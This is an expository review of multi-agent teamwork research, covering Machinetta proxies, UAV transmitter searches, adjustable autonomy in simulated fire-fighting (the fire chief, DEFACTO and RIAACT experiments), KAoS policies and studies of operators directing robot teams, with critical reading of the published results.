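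The two groups had made different assumptions about radio signals, and the engineers had difficulty finding the differences because Machinetta's general-purpose code was so abstract. They could use the software without rewriting it, but tracing a particular variable was hard for anyone who didn't already know the program.

### What flew and what was simulated

The aircraft, made by Procerus, had a wingspan of 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). L-3 first flew three of them in close formation above a transmitter to check that their sensors gave consistent readings and to measure how much the readings varied. It then flew the cooperative search for transmitters. The results agreed qualitatively with those from the detailed simulator.

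During these flights, an aircraft sometimes circled a single waypoint instead of continuing its search. The proxies were sending updates so quickly that commands for different aircraft collided on the way, and some waypoints were lost. An aircraft that reached its last waypoint without receiving another one circled there. The same fault appeared in the detailed simulator, which used the same interface software and could also lose messages, but not in Carnegie Mellon's simpler simulator.

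The helicopter company's failures had involved messages between team members, but here the message was lost between a proxy and its own aircraft. The other proxies might have received the circling aircraft's planned path and sent their own aircraft elsewhere, leaving the area unsearched until the proxies planned new paths. A proxy architecture thus adds a link that can fail even when every proxy coordinates correctly.

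The engineers found the fault fairly easy to correct, and its consequences were mild because of the system's design. If an aircraft without new instructions had kept its course and speed, it could have left the area, as simulated aircraft had done in a very early test for a different reason. If the proxies had controlled the aircraft directly instead of through waypoints, a lost message could have caused a crash.

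Scerri and colleagues had not yet flown the camera search when they published their account, and their experiments with larger teams also took place only in simulation. Teams of 20 aircraft found all the transmitters with less flying per aircraft than teams of ten, but with more flying in total, so a user would have to choose between a faster search and lower fuel use.

Adding transmitters made the team less accurate. The researchers counted a false alarm whenever the system ordered a picture more than a kilometre from any real target. In ten simulated runs of each configuration, they found no false alarms with one transmitter but a significant number with several, because overlapping signals were ambiguous.

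They also found that aircraft tended to pass a transmitter, get a rough idea of its location, and then leave to explore elsewhere. The estimate often stayed too vague for the team to send a camera until it had searched most of the map. When the researchers rewarded aircraft for examining small areas of very high entropy, a team of 20 located the first of three transmitters about 40% sooner. The time to find all three fell by much less, perhaps because the aircraft explored less.

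The flights are good evidence that Machinetta's core could move from simulation to real vehicles without being rewritten, but they provide much less evidence about the features designed for people. Scerri and colleagues do not describe the proxies offering a role to a person or referring a coordination decision to a person. A person could watch the video, or take control from the proxies altogether through safety software that L-3 had added outside Machinetta.

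## What it means to treat the operator as a team member

Machinetta's design for earthquake rescue makes people members of the team, whereas in the search for radio transmitters they were outside the team of aircraft. The fire chief and the paramedic each have a proxy, so the team can offer them roles and rely on them, as it does with a fire truck.

### What a proxy records about its member

Machinetta and the earlier office proxies use much the same kinds of information about a person as about a robot:

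| Information | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | For example, finding people and leading them to safety | For example, treating injuries |
| Cost of a message | Low, if the interface can write to the robot's memory | An interruption, and sometimes a fee or a colleague's time |
| Chance and speed of a reply | Nearly certain and immediate over a good link | Uncertain, and slower when the person is away from a desk |
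| Current roles | What the robot is already doing for the team | What the person is already doing for the team |
| Willingness | Not normally an issue | In the office, the person's bids and earlier choices |

The calculations are the same for the operator and a robot, and only the values differ. In the formula for a transfer-of-control strategy, the operator is distinguished only by good decisions and slow, uncertain replies. A robot with the same traits would have the same values.

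This lets a designer write one plan for a mixed team. The fire-fighting template needs no separate branch for people, and a robot and a paramedic can exchange jobs because both jobs are written as roles in the same notation. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, contrast such designs with traditional single-agent models, which treated everyone else as part of the environment. An agent using such a model can't represent what a person believes or how she makes decisions.

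Scerri and colleagues also expected people to benefit. Team members actively work at staying coordinated, so nobody has to behave exactly as the others predicted. This freedom matters to people, who judge situations well and are unlikely to be satisfied with rigid roles.

Some of what the record omits, such as fatigue, could be represented by a number. Scerri and colleagues recognize that someone who does a task well when fresh may do it badly when tired or stressed, but they leave this to the design of the interface and the communication algorithm. The record lists the same capabilities for a firefighter after 14 hours on duty as at the start. The strategy formula could include fatigue, because it lets the quality of the user's decision change over time, but someone would have to measure how tired the user was. In the earlier example, an answer worth 10 from a user at her desk justified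 waiting ten minutes. If tiredness reduced its value to 4, the best time limit would fall to about six minutes.

Authority is harder to add, because the formula ranks decision-makers by the expected quality of their decisions. A fire chief is entitled to set priorities even when a program would set them better. The rules that office users wrote for Friday came closest to recording this entitlement, since they could force Friday to ask the user. The record doesn't cover responsibility either. A chief may receive a role only after the proxies for ten trucks have declined it and few options remain, but any later inquiry would question her, not the proxies.

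A proxy also can't pass on a reason that its vocabulary doesn't cover. Suppose a firefighter declines a role because the building's only staircase has collapsed. If the plan has no entry for staircases, her proxy can only report that she refused, and the team offers the role to the next firefighter, who can't get upstairs either.

### Accepting work on a person's behalf

A proxy may accept a role without asking the team member it represents. This makes little difference for a robot that starts work whenever its proxy tells it to. But when a Friday proxy volunteered Tambe for a talk he didn't want to give, the team was counting on a speaker who hadn't agreed to speak.

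Joint intentions theory requires team members to mutually believe that they all want to achieve the goal. Proxies can record this belief about an operator who doesn't have the goal. The team then can't rely on her to fulfill a member's duty to report. If she alone learns that the goal can't be achieved, she has no reason to tell the team, because she doesn't know she has joined it.

Machinetta's division into components can hide how much a person has agreed to. Scerri and colleagues mention that an interface might infer a person's answer from their emotional reaction. The adjustable autonomy component has no information about how the interface obtained an answer, so it would give a guess based on a frown the same weight as a spoken refusal.

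Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player*, describe what such a commitment lacks. They argue that people who work together enter a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination, even if this means setting aside some of their own short-term goals. They must keep renewing the agreement, and anyone who intends to drop out must signal this. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers to warn others that he will no longer drive predictably. A proxy can send signals for its member, but they are useful only if they reflect what she intends.

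Asking her every time would bring back the delays and interruptions that proxies are supposed to reduce. It would be less disruptive to label each acceptance as coming from the person or the proxy. If only a proxy had accepted, the team could keep a second crew available until the person confirmed.

Better models of people can also reduce the number of interruptions. Gal and Grosz describe an algorithm by Ofra Amir and colleagues that selects the information most relevant to each team member. In a laboratory study, people were more productive and felt less burdened with the algorithm than with standard approaches. This is encouraging for the proxies' general method, but the study concerned sharing information with people, not accepting work on their behalf.

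### When a person overrules the algorithm

Machinetta lets people depart from the team's usual coordination for reasons that nobody defined in advance. When the chief takes over the role of allocating a truck, the proxies have to carry out her choice even if their own rule, such as sending the nearest capable truck, would have led to a different one. She can also end a plan, because under STEAM's protocol a single member's report can end it for everyone.

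Suppose the chief sends the nearest truck past a burning warehouse to a smaller fire at a school. She may know that 200 evacuees are sheltering at the school, or she may have misread the map after a long shift. The proxies receive the same instruction in both cases and have no information to distinguish them.

It is also unclear how long the chief's decision lasts. Team members can still exchange roles after a central allocation, so two trucks might swap fires to shorten their journeys. That would undo the chief's choice, and she had no way to record the reason for it.

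Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, distinguish adaptation that people control from adaptation that machines control. People don't always divide work well between themselves and automated systems, so a machine might prompt them to take over a task or take it over itself. Stowers and colleagues warn that letting the machine take over threatens human agency. But if the machine always obeys, the harm depends on which fire chief is in charge.

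A proxy could instead state its objection, wait briefly for a reply and then obey. This would require some form of negotiation, which STEAM leaves out. Klein and colleagues include goal negotiation among their ten challenges. They criticize planning software that takes a set of goals and produces a plan as if it could cover every situation.

### Is "teammate" the right word?

Klein and colleagues set four requirements for joint activity. The participants must enter into a Basic Compact, be able to predict one another, be able to redirect one another, and maintain common ground, which is the shared knowledge and assumptions that let them understand each other's signals. In 2004, Klein and colleagues wrote that models of shared intentions, such as STEAM's, had achieved limited success among software agents. But they concluded that no automation, existing or on the horizon, could enter fully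 into the kind of compact that people make.

Several of the challenges that Klein and colleagues describe correspond to weaknesses in the proxies. General teamwork models typically require a member to announce that it has failed or is about to fail. Klein and colleagues ask how an agent can tell that a teammate is having trouble but has not failed yet, a case that STEAM's repair rules miss. On an aircraft, automation may compensate for ice on a wing without showing the crew. When it reaches its limit, the crew has to take over late and unprepared. The usual solution, an alarm with a fixed threshold, tends to go off too early or too late. Machinetta's limit on the number of offers before a person takes over has the same defect.

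Klein and colleagues also point out that adaptation can make a system less predictable, and operators may then be reluctant to adapt their own behaviour to it. For example, when TEAMCORE's proxies skip a slow missile query, an operator who expects the query may not understand why the helicopters are flying high. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that designers must build in ways for users to see what automated agents are doing and will do next, and to redirect them easily, from the beginning. TEAMCORE's proxies began announcing the landing-zone plan only after operators had complained.

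Displaying information doesn't guarantee common ground. At an army exercise, Klein and colleagues saw a brigade commander call a member of his staff to make sure that person had noticed a new event on their shared display. The display couldn't show the commander who had seen the event. Similarly, a proxy's record that a message arrived doesn't show whether the operator noticed it.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, list adjustable autonomy among earlier approaches to team-like cooperation and instead centre design on interdependence. Adjustable autonomy determines who makes a decision, while interdependence concerns what the participants need from one another as they work. In Machinetta's rescue scenario, the robot has a microphone and speaker so that a paramedic elsewhere can talk to an injured person. The paramedic would need the robot to stay close and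 keep still during the conversation, but a proxy treats such details as task decisions for the team member it represents. Johnson and Vera (2019) call the lack of "teaming intelligence" one of the most prominent gaps in intelligent systems and argue that it can affect their performance, resilience and even viability.

Gal and Grosz question whether every mixed group is a team, because they hold that collaboration requires an overarching goal that all participants share. A self-driving car must coordinate with pedestrians and other drivers, but they have no common destination and are not a team. The same may be true of some office groups, where a person whose proxy volunteers her for a talk may have quite different goals that week.

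People may also expect too much of a machine they regard as a teammate. Stowers and colleagues report that people tend to judge sufficiently intelligent machines much as they judge other people, and look for human likeness where it may not exist. Altruism and an effort to build relationships are among the qualities that make a machine seem like a teammate, but people don't necessarily treat the machine that way in return. In a study by Arlette van Wissen and colleagues, which Gal and Grosz cite, people trusted computer agents in negotiations as much as they trusted other people but treated them less fairly.

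The video game Dota 2 provided one test of the broader dispute. OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, beat a team of top human players, but the networks performed worse when they had human partners. Stowers and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes this to the networks having learned only from playing with one another. Success among machines is therefore weak evidence that they will work well with people, and this also applies to STEAM's results with simulated pilots. The language models' mistakes in the *Sanzaru* puzzles showed that giving a program an accurate description of its teammates is not enough either.

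Klein, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their co-authors give a limited defence of the word "team" in their paper. They imagine that agents may eventually be team members in the way a young child or a novice can be, taking language too literally, anticipating poorly and missing nuance. Researchers might develop restricted compacts suited to such agents. Software has become much better with language since 2004, but the comparison is still useful. Experienced colleagues supervise a novice and don't give him full responsibility, but they expect him to tell them when he is in trouble.

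Stowers and colleagues also doubt that a machine needs every human social skill to be an effective teammate. They concentrate on communication, coordination and adaptation, which matter in any team. Scerri and colleagues require even less of a teammate. For them, teamwork imposes constraints on members, such as reporting success and failure, because these make the group more robust. A proxy can meet those constraints, so the objections don't refute this use of the word "teammate". But the word is misleading if it leads an operator to expect the proxies to notice that she is exhausted or understand why she overruled them.

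### Policies that represent authority

KAoS, a system from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, represents some of what the proxies leave out. It regulates robots and software agents through policies. Authorization policies permit or forbid an action in a given situation, while obligation policies require an action or waive the requirement. People can change the policies during a mission without changing the robots' code. Klein and colleagues favour such policies because people can use them to limit an agent's autonomy according to how competent they think it is in a particular context.

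One set of policies describes a chain of command:

- A robot may carry out actions that its team leader requests.
- It may accept requests from anyone higher in the chain of command, but must notify its leader.
- It may not carry out requests from just anybody.
- It may act on its own initiative, but must notify its leader when it starts and finishes.

These policies apply only to the robots, whereas joint intentions theory gives every team member the same duties. A robot must also tell whoever requested a task when it has completed, abandoned or failed at it, but the operator has no matching duty. This avoids committing the operator to anything she hasn't endorsed. It also removes a protection for the robots, because an operator who learns that a search has become pointless has no obligation to tell them.

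The duty to report makes silence informative. If an operator sends a robot to a distant point and hears nothing, she can assume it is still on its way, provided its radio works. Other policies remove unnecessary messages. A robot doesn't have to acknowledge a direct steering command, because the operator can see it move. It doesn't have to acknowledge a question either, because it will answer. These exceptions take priority over the general duty to acknowledge requests, so KAoS can resolve the conflict automatically. Unlike STEAM, KAoS needs no estimates of cost or risk to leave out a message, but somebody has to foresee the exceptions.

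An outdoor exercise tested KAoS on a cluttered Navy pier. Two people and five robots formed mixed subteams, communicated over ordinary wireless, and searched for an intruder they had to apprehend. The exercise showed that policies could regulate a team of people and physical robots in the field. But it demonstrated only one scenario, so it can't show whether the team performed better than it would have with proxies or with a person controlling each robot.

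### Joint activity graphs

*Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), from the same institute, builds interdependence into the description of the activity. A joint activity graph has five parts:

G = (J, s, I, O, B).

J is the set of smaller activities that make up the whole, and s is a function that combines their results. It can be a simple AND or OR, as in STEAM, or something more complex, such as an average. I and O are the inputs and outputs, and B specifies which outputs serve as inputs elsewhere.

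For a flight to a given location, the inputs might be the destination and the known obstacles. One activity uses them to plan a path, and the next follows that path. If a teammate discovers a new obstacle, the graph shows that this matters to whoever is flying the route. An agent can therefore use the data each activity needs to work out whom to inform, whereas STEAM relies on the designer's declarations.

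The graph doesn't specify a team, so a separate program, the JAG Engine, tracks who is taking part in which activity. Designers can divide an activity differently for different members. A person may simply grab an object, while a robot's grab may be divided into steps such as locating the object and choosing an approach, so that a teammate can help with any of them. Dividing activities this way handles interdependence within a task better than a role that one member accepts as a whole. Through a suitable interface, people could also accept or reject a proposed course of action, or propose another.

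The developers tested the graphs with all-machine teams in a version of capture the flag. Small aircraft carried the flag, while ground units that couldn't move by themselves served as mines and sent enemy aircraft back to base. Teams of five to 23 played in simulation and teams of five or six with real hardware, all using the same graph. If the enemy put all the attackers out of action, another aircraft would detect that no teammate was going for the flag and take over. The teams did at least as well as centrally controlled ones, and coped better with communication breakdowns and the loss of members.

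One failure in these games is relevant to human override. An aircraft was carrying a mine when the loss of a teammate made it switch to fetching the flag. It didn't put the mine down first, so it kept trying to grab the flag and failing. The developers found they had to specify how an agent should clean up after an interruption. A fire chief who ends a plan halfway could cause the same problem, even if ending the plan is the right decision.

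In a separate project, the developers have used the graphs to model human search and rescue teams. A program observes the team and partially models what each person is thinking, in order to predict errors and intervene to prevent them. The developers report some initial success with the modelling.

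## Experiments with people directing proxy-coordinated teams

A fire chief may be the team's best judge of which fire matters most, but she is slower than any proxy and can attend to only a few things at once. Machinetta's developers therefore first varied how soon the proxies referred an unfilled role to her.

### The fire chief experiment

Scerri and colleagues built a test platform in which a robot and a paramedic searched a real building, while the fires and fire trucks existed only in RoboCup Rescue, a simulator of a city after an earthquake. The fire chief experiment ran in the simulator. Three people played the chief, in charge of either three or ten fire brigades. The maxAsked limit determined whether the proxies passed an unfilled role to the chief at once, after asking every capable brigade, or never.

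Scerri, Pynadath and colleagues reported the mean damage in 2003. Lower numbers are better.

| When the chief receives a role | 3 brigades | 10 brigades |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 58 | 52 |
| After every capable brigade has been asked | 73 | 42 |
| Never | 74 | 73 |

With three brigades, immediate referral reduced the damage by 22% compared with leaving the chief out, while late referral made almost no difference. With ten brigades, immediate referral reduced it by 29% and late referral by 42%.

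The chief's workload could explain why the order changed. Three brigades can take on only a few roles at once, so the chief has time to consider each assignment on the map. With ten brigades, immediate referral gives her more roles than she can assign promptly, and fires spread in the meantime. If the proxies ask the brigades first, they fill the easy roles and she handles only the difficult ones.

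Asking every brigade also means making three offers per role in the small team and ten in the large one. If each brigade again accepts with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chief is left with 34% of the roles in the small team but only 3% in the large one. Late referral therefore relieves her of much more work in the larger team.

Late referral did little for the small team, perhaps because all three brigades were already busy by then and the chief had nobody to send. Her workload doesn't explain it, since she should have had time for the roles she received.

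The bottom row is also odd because, without a chief, seven more brigades reduced the damage only from 74 to 73. If there were enough fires for them all, the proxies used them poorly. In that case, the chief's large contribution with ten brigades may partly reflect how badly the early allocation method worked without her.

Only three people took part and the scores varied widely within each condition, so the difference between 52 and 42 could easily be due to chance. The paper also reports the chief's load inconsistently, as 716 roles in its text but 864 in its table, and some of its percentages don't seem to agree either. The workload explanation is plausible, but this experiment can't establish it.

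### DEFACTO: who should allocate the fire engines?

In *The Future of Disaster Response* (2005), Schurr, Marecki and colleagues described a more thorough experiment with the same simulator. Their system, DEFACTO, combined Machinetta proxies with a display for an incident commander. They developed it after consulting the Los Angeles fire department about disasters such as an airliner crashing into the city and starting many fires at once.

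Friday's transfer-of-control strategies passed one decision between one program and its user. DEFACTO extended them to a whole team, so that control could pass from all the proxies together to the commander:

| Strategy | Who assigns engines to fires |
|---|---|
| A_T | The proxies make every assignment. |
| H | The commander makes every assignment. |
| AH | Each proxy acts individually and gives the commander any task that its engine can't perform immediately. |
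| A_T H | The whole team of proxies tries first, and the commander gets a task only if they all fail to place it. |

A_T resembles the fire chief conditions in which a role never reached the chief, and H resembles those in which it reached her at once. A_T H resembles referring the role to her late.

#### A model of the commander's limits

Schurr and colleagues first wrote a mathematical model to predict when a commander would help. They assumed that she makes better decisions than the proxies but starts later, and that she can control only a limited number of engines, however many are available.

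Let n be the number of engines, D the number of tasks and Q the quality of the proxies' decisions. At each time step, every engine completes one task, and the team loses one point for each unfinished task. Over T steps, the proxies alone are worth

EU(A_T) = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ [ nQ − (D − nt) ].

If the commander has control instead, her decisions have a higher quality Q_H, but they begin only at step h and cover only m engines. The value is then

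EU(H) = Σₜ₌ₕᵀ [ mQ_H − (D − m(t − h)) ] − D(h − 1),

where the last term is the loss from leaving every task unfinished until she starts. Under A_T H, the proxies work during these early steps and the commander takes over at step h.

To see what the model predicts, take 30 tasks and three time steps, with Q = 10, Q_H = 25 and h = 2. Suppose the commander can control three engines out of four, but only four out of ten. With these invented numbers, the model gives:

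| Strategy | 4 engines | 10 engines |
|---|---|---|
| A_T | 54 | 270 |
| H | 63 | 114 |
| A_T H | 115 | 244 |

With four engines, both strategies that involve the commander do better than the proxies working alone. With ten, the proxies alone do best, because the commander's better decisions don't make up for the six engines she can't attend to. The model leaves those engines idle once she takes over, and her results in it would be better if the proxies kept directing them.

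Schurr and colleagues plotted the same equations for four kinds of commander. A commander's contribution rose faster in small teams if she made better decisions. When she could control more engines, her contribution kept rising in larger teams before it levelled off and the proxies contributed more than she did.

#### Three commanders, 27 runs each

Three volunteers tested H, AH and A_T H with 4, 6 and 10 engines. Each volunteer did three 15-minute runs of every combination, a total of 27 runs that took about nine hours, including two hours of practice. They worked from a flat map that listed the tasks they had to assign. Schurr and colleagues averaged the number of buildings saved over the three runs and compared it with the result for the proxies alone, which saved 50 buildings with four engines.

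With four engines, the strategies that involved a commander generally did better than the proxies alone. With ten, the proxies alone did better than every strategy that involved the first or the third volunteer. The results of the proxies alone improved with each increase in team size, so the larger teams still had useful work to do.

Adding engines sometimes made the mixed teams perform worse. When the second and third volunteers went from four engines to six, their teams saved fewer buildings under both AH and A_T H. The scores recovered with ten engines. The model can't produce this drop, because in the model adding engines never lowers a strategy's value. Schurr and colleagues left the cause for future work. Each score is an average of only three runs, so the drop could be due to chance, but that is less plausible because it appeared for two people and two strategies.

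Consulting the whole team of proxies before the commander usually seemed sensible. With four engines, this strategy (A_T H) did better than H for all three volunteers. But AH, in which each proxy passed the decision to the commander as soon as its own engine couldn't do the task, sometimes did even better.

Since no strategy was best in every case, Schurr and colleagues suggest estimating a commander's ability first. She could direct four engines under H, and the designer could compare her score with that of the proxies alone. The better she did, the larger the teams it would be worth involving her in. The experiment did not test this procedure, and a good score with four engines would not have predicted the drop at six.

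The volunteers also faced the same fires in every run. A commander who has fought the same fires 20 times has learned where they spread, so the later runs may overstate how well she would do in an unfamiliar disaster. This makes the cases in which people did worse than the proxies more striking.

#### Why the two fire experiments disagree

Schurr and colleagues contrast their results with those of Scerri's group, who had concluded that human involvement always helps. In the earlier experiment, fire chiefs with ten brigades reduced the damage from 73 to 42 or 52, whereas two of the three volunteers in Schurr's DEFACTO experiment made the result worse when they had ten engines.

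This could have happened even if the people did not differ much in ability. In the earlier experiment, the proxies gained almost nothing from seven extra brigades, so a chief had a lot of room to improve the results. In DEFACTO, the proxies made good use of extra engines, so a person who took over an assignment replaced a better decision. The team size at which a commander stops being useful therefore depends on the proxies as well as the commander. As allocation algorithms improve, that size should shrink, unless the commander's information or display improves too.

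The two experiments also had different measures, damage in one and buildings saved in the other, so their scores can't be compared directly.

#### Would a better display help?

A commander who makes poor assignments may lack information that the engines have. DEFACTO's display could also show the city in three dimensions and let the commander move down to street level to see what an engine faced. The researchers built the model of their university's campus and its surroundings from laser scans in two days.

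They tested this view separately with 20 people who knew the campus. On average, participants took 29.3 seconds to find a particular building on the flat map and 17.1 seconds in the three-dimensional view. Participants then assigned engines to two burning buildings using the map alone. When they saw the same scene in three dimensions, 90% changed their assignment.

That shows the extra view affected people's decisions, but the test didn't measure whether the new assignments were better. Everyone also saw the map first, and people may change an answer simply because someone shows them more information and asks again. The three volunteers used only the map, so it's unclear whether the three-dimensional view would have prevented their poor results.

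### RIAACT: when the person and the agents disagree

The DEFACTO results contradicted an assumption behind Friday's strategies that a person's answer is correct and final. In 2008, Schurr and colleagues dropped this assumption in a method called RIAACT (Resolving Inconsistencies with Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time). If the agents expect a commander's order to make the team's results substantially worse, they can try to resolve the disagreement before carrying out the order.

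A decision can be in one of seven states. In two, either the agents or the person has control of it. In four, one side has made the decision and the other either objects or does not. In the last, the team has carried the decision out. Four actions move a decision between states: transferring control, deciding, resolving a disagreement and executing the decision.

RIAACT determines whether there is enough time to try to resolve a disagreement, but it doesn't specify how to resolve it. For example, the agents might show the commander a blocked road, or she might tell them about a school full of evacuees.

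#### Planning in continuous time

Friday's model divided time into small steps, which would be a bigger problem in a fire, where a few seconds matter. If the steps are too long, the plan may miss the last moment when discussion is worthwhile. If they are very short, the number of states grows until the computer can't find a policy quickly enough.

RIAACT uses a time-dependent Markov decision process instead. Each action has a probability distribution for how long it takes, and each state has a function for its value at every moment before the deadline. The resulting policy, π(s, t), gives the best action for state s and any remaining time t, without needing a separate state for each second.

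Schurr and colleagues give an example in which resolving a disagreement takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. A person needs about three seconds to decide, and an agent about half a second. The policy includes these rules:

| Situation | Best action |
|---|---|
| The agents have control | Transfer the decision to the person until 3.9 seconds before the deadline, and decide after that. |
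| The person has control | Let her decide if more than 3.6 seconds remain. Otherwise, transfer the decision to the agents. |
| The agents have decided and she objects | Try to resolve the disagreement if at least 14.8 seconds remain. Otherwise, execute the decision. |

The last threshold follows from the rewards. An agent's decision saves six buildings if the person agrees with it and five if she doesn't, but the team gets nothing if it misses the deadline. Resolving the disagreement is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of finishing in time is greater than 5/6, or 83%. The team needs a little over 14 seconds to have that chance, given this distribution of resolution times and the half second it takes to execute the decision. This is close to the policy's threshold of 14.8 seconds.

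The rewards listed for the person's decisions have the same problem. They are 7.5 buildings if the agents object and 6 if they don't, so resolving a disagreement would lower the team's reward by 1.5 buildings. Yet the published policy for this case also includes times when resolving the disagreement is better. The two values may be switched.

#### Joint commitments to settle a disagreement

Disagreement can itself create a coordination problem. If six engines all object to the same order, their six proxies might start separate discussions with the commander. Pynadath and Tambe's results on teams penalized for sending messages suggest that finding an optimal policy for all six proxies together would take far too much computation.

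RIAACT avoids this by treating the policy as a team plan, which one agent computes and sends to the rest. When an agent detects a disagreement, it starts a joint commitment to resolve the disagreement, so the others don't begin conflicting attempts. An agent that learns the disagreement is settled, or can't be, must tell the team. The agents use joint intentions theory to coordinate with each other and the decision process to determine how to deal with the person.

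#### Results with a simulated person

In the main test, six fire engines had received an order that their agents objected to, with 8.7 seconds left before the fires would become uncontrollable. A program played the commander so that the researchers could repeat the situation. They assumed that the agents' objection was useful in half the cases. They compared RIAACT with always accepting the person's decision and always rejecting it, averaging the results over 50 runs.

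RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed rule. Its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve, as the deadline would suggest. If resolving a disagreement takes three seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one, the agents are almost certain to finish within 8.7 seconds. The chance falls to about 48% with an average of nine seconds and a standard deviation of five, and to about 5% with an average of twelve and a standard deviation of two. RIAACT's advantage in this last case was the smallest of the five tested, but still statistically significant (p = 0.016).

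The experiment's setup favoured RIAACT. If an objection is useful half the time, always accepting orders and always rejecting them must each be wrong in half the cases. A method that can find out whether the objection is useful should beat both whenever there is enough time. The simulated commander also didn't get annoyed, become distracted from other fires or give in to a mistaken objection. The results show that the timing calculation works when its assumptions hold, but not whether a real commander would make better decisions after such an exchange.

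Even so, RIAACT addresses the objection that Machinetta's proxies had to carry out a chief's order even if it was a mistake. Its agents can raise a concern but cannot block the order indefinitely, because the team executes it if there is too little time for discussion.

### Search robots in a damaged building

The fire commanders assigned vehicles but didn't drive them. An operator of search robots may have to assign and drive them, and also has to watch their cameras.

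Researchers had often used the attention each robot requires to estimate how many robots one person can manage. Wang and Lewis (2007), in *Human control for cooperating robot teams*, point out that robots which cooperate by themselves should require less. In a hypothetical case where switching between robots takes no time, one person can manage four robots that each need 15 seconds of attention per minute. If five of those seconds go to keeping a robot from duplicating the others' work, automatic cooperation reduces its demand to ten seconds, and the same person can manage six.

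To study such teams, researchers connected Machinetta to USARSim, a simulator that reproduces the physics of robots moving over rubble and what their sensors detect. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* describes the first tests, in which participants used three simulated robots to search a damaged building for victims. Each robot's camera could turn and tilt but covered only 45 degrees at a time, so participants could easily miss a victim just outside the picture. These tests did not yet use all of Machinetta's coordination abilities.

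Wang and Lewis compared three ways of controlling a small team:

- In the manual condition, the operator controlled each robot independently.
- In the autonomous condition, the cooperating robots explored without an operator.
- In the mixed condition, the robots cooperated while the operator could also direct them.

The mixed teams found more victims and searched a larger area than either of the others. They therefore did better with a person than without one, unlike the ten-engine DEFACTO teams. Wang and Lewis also found that operators who switched their attention between robots more frequently performed better in both the manual and mixed conditions.

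The comparison with manual control doesn't isolate the benefit of the proxies, because robots in the mixed condition could both explore by themselves and coordinate with one another, and either ability would save the operator work. Separating the two effects would have required a fourth condition, with robots that explored autonomously but didn't coordinate.

The finding about attention is a correlation. Operators who switch often may do better because they catch problems early, or they may be more skilled, solving each problem faster and so having more time to switch. Telling every operator to switch more often would not necessarily help.

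It is also hard to judge from a small team when operators become overloaded. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) report that people who directed robots by giving them waypoints in a similar search task were at or beyond their limits with 12 robots.

Lee and colleagues then assigned two operators to 24 robots. The operators either took 12 robots each or shared responsibility for all 24, an arrangement called the call center. Operators with separate teams searched somewhat larger areas but did not find more victims than those who shared the robots.

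Sharing lets an operator with nothing urgent to do help a busy colleague. But each operator then has to keep track of twice as many robots, and the two have to coordinate so that they don't both respond to the same one. The small difference suggests that these advantages and drawbacks nearly balanced out in this task.

Sklar (2011) described the same difficulty for teams that search for survivors or clear landmines. Robots that require too much input overwhelm the operator, but the mission suffers if they consult her too rarely. Sklar considered the right amount of input an unsolved problem, although the fire chief experiment had varied it eight years earlier.

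### Setting a strategy and interrupting a plan

All these systems involve the person while the team is already working. People can instead set a strategy and leave individual assignments to software. *Automated Adaptation of Strategic Guidance* applies this approach to disaster response, where most goals become known only after the mission has begun and unexpected events can disrupt plans.

Human planners use a special language to restrict which agents may work on which goals. The system then chooses the assignments and adjusts them as the situation changes. For example, a planner might reserve two ambulances for the hospital district without saying which patient each should collect. This one decision covers many later assignments, so the planner does not have to answer a question about each one.

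Teams that used the system outperformed an extensively trained team that coordinated by radio and had a traditional command center. They also outperformed a team with a different kind of software assistance. The first comparison is particularly useful because the fire experiments did not compare the system with a good human organization. The second suggests that the advantage came at least partly from the strategy language, or the way the system carried it out, and not just from having software support.

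However, a strategy can't cover every surprise. *Interacting with Team Oriented Plans in Multi-Robot Systems* (Farinelli et al., 2017) studied how an operator can interrupt a plan while a team of robotic boats is carrying it out. The boats had to visit a set of specified locations. The operator might want to intervene if she saw a danger the boats couldn't detect, such as an approaching rowing team. Previously, she would usually have had to restart the whole plan afterwards.

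Farinelli and colleagues represent the plan as a coloured Petri net. A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move tokens between them. A transition can occur only when all the tokens it needs are present. In a coloured net, tokens also carry data, such as which boat they stand for. For example, one place might hold the tokens of boats that are travelling, and a transition could move a boat's token to the next place when the boat arrives.

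The designer adds the possible interruptions to the same net, so the plan also specifies how the boats resume their work. Farinelli and colleagues tested three cases:

- The operator withdraws one boat from the plan.
- She stops the plan and sends all the boats to an assembly point.
- She makes several boats cross a dangerous area one at a time.

A Petri net can represent the third case with a single permission token. A boat needs the token to enter the area and returns it on leaving, so only one boat can be there at a time.

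Compared with the earlier approach, built-in interruptions reduced the time to complete the plan by up to 48% and operator actions by up to 80%. The savings would be smaller for a plan that the operator rarely interrupts. The researchers also showed that the method works outside simulation by using it on real boats.

Built-in interruptions address a problem from the capture-the-flag games, where an aircraft switched tasks without putting down the mine it was carrying. With the boats, the designer has to specify in advance what each kind of interruption does to unfinished work. The designer does not have to foresee the operator's reasons, because the plan handles a withdrawal in the same way whether the operator withdraws a boat because of a rowing team, a storm or a suspicion.

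Farinelli and colleagues thus make the operator's intervention final, whereas under RIAACT a commander's decision is no longer final. Both choices can be sensible, because withdrawing a boat by mistake may only delay the mission, while sending every fire engine to the wrong fire may do irreversible damage.

### What the studies varied and measured

| Study | Team | What varied | What the researchers measured |
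|---|---|---|---|
| Fire chief | A person with 3 or 10 simulated brigades | When the chief received a role | Damage and the chief's load |
| Schurr and colleagues, DEFACTO | A person with 4, 6 or 10 simulated engines | Who made the assignments | Buildings saved |
| Schurr and colleagues, RIAACT | A simulated person with 6 simulated engines | How the agents treated an order they objected to, and how long a discussion took | Buildings saved |
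| Wang and Lewis | A small team of simulated robots, with or without an operator | Manual, mixed or autonomous control | Victims found, area searched and switches of attention |
| Lee and colleagues | Two people with 24 robots | Separate or shared control | Victims found and area searched |
| Farinelli and colleagues | An operator with several robotic boats | Whether the plan included interruptions | Completion time and operator actions |

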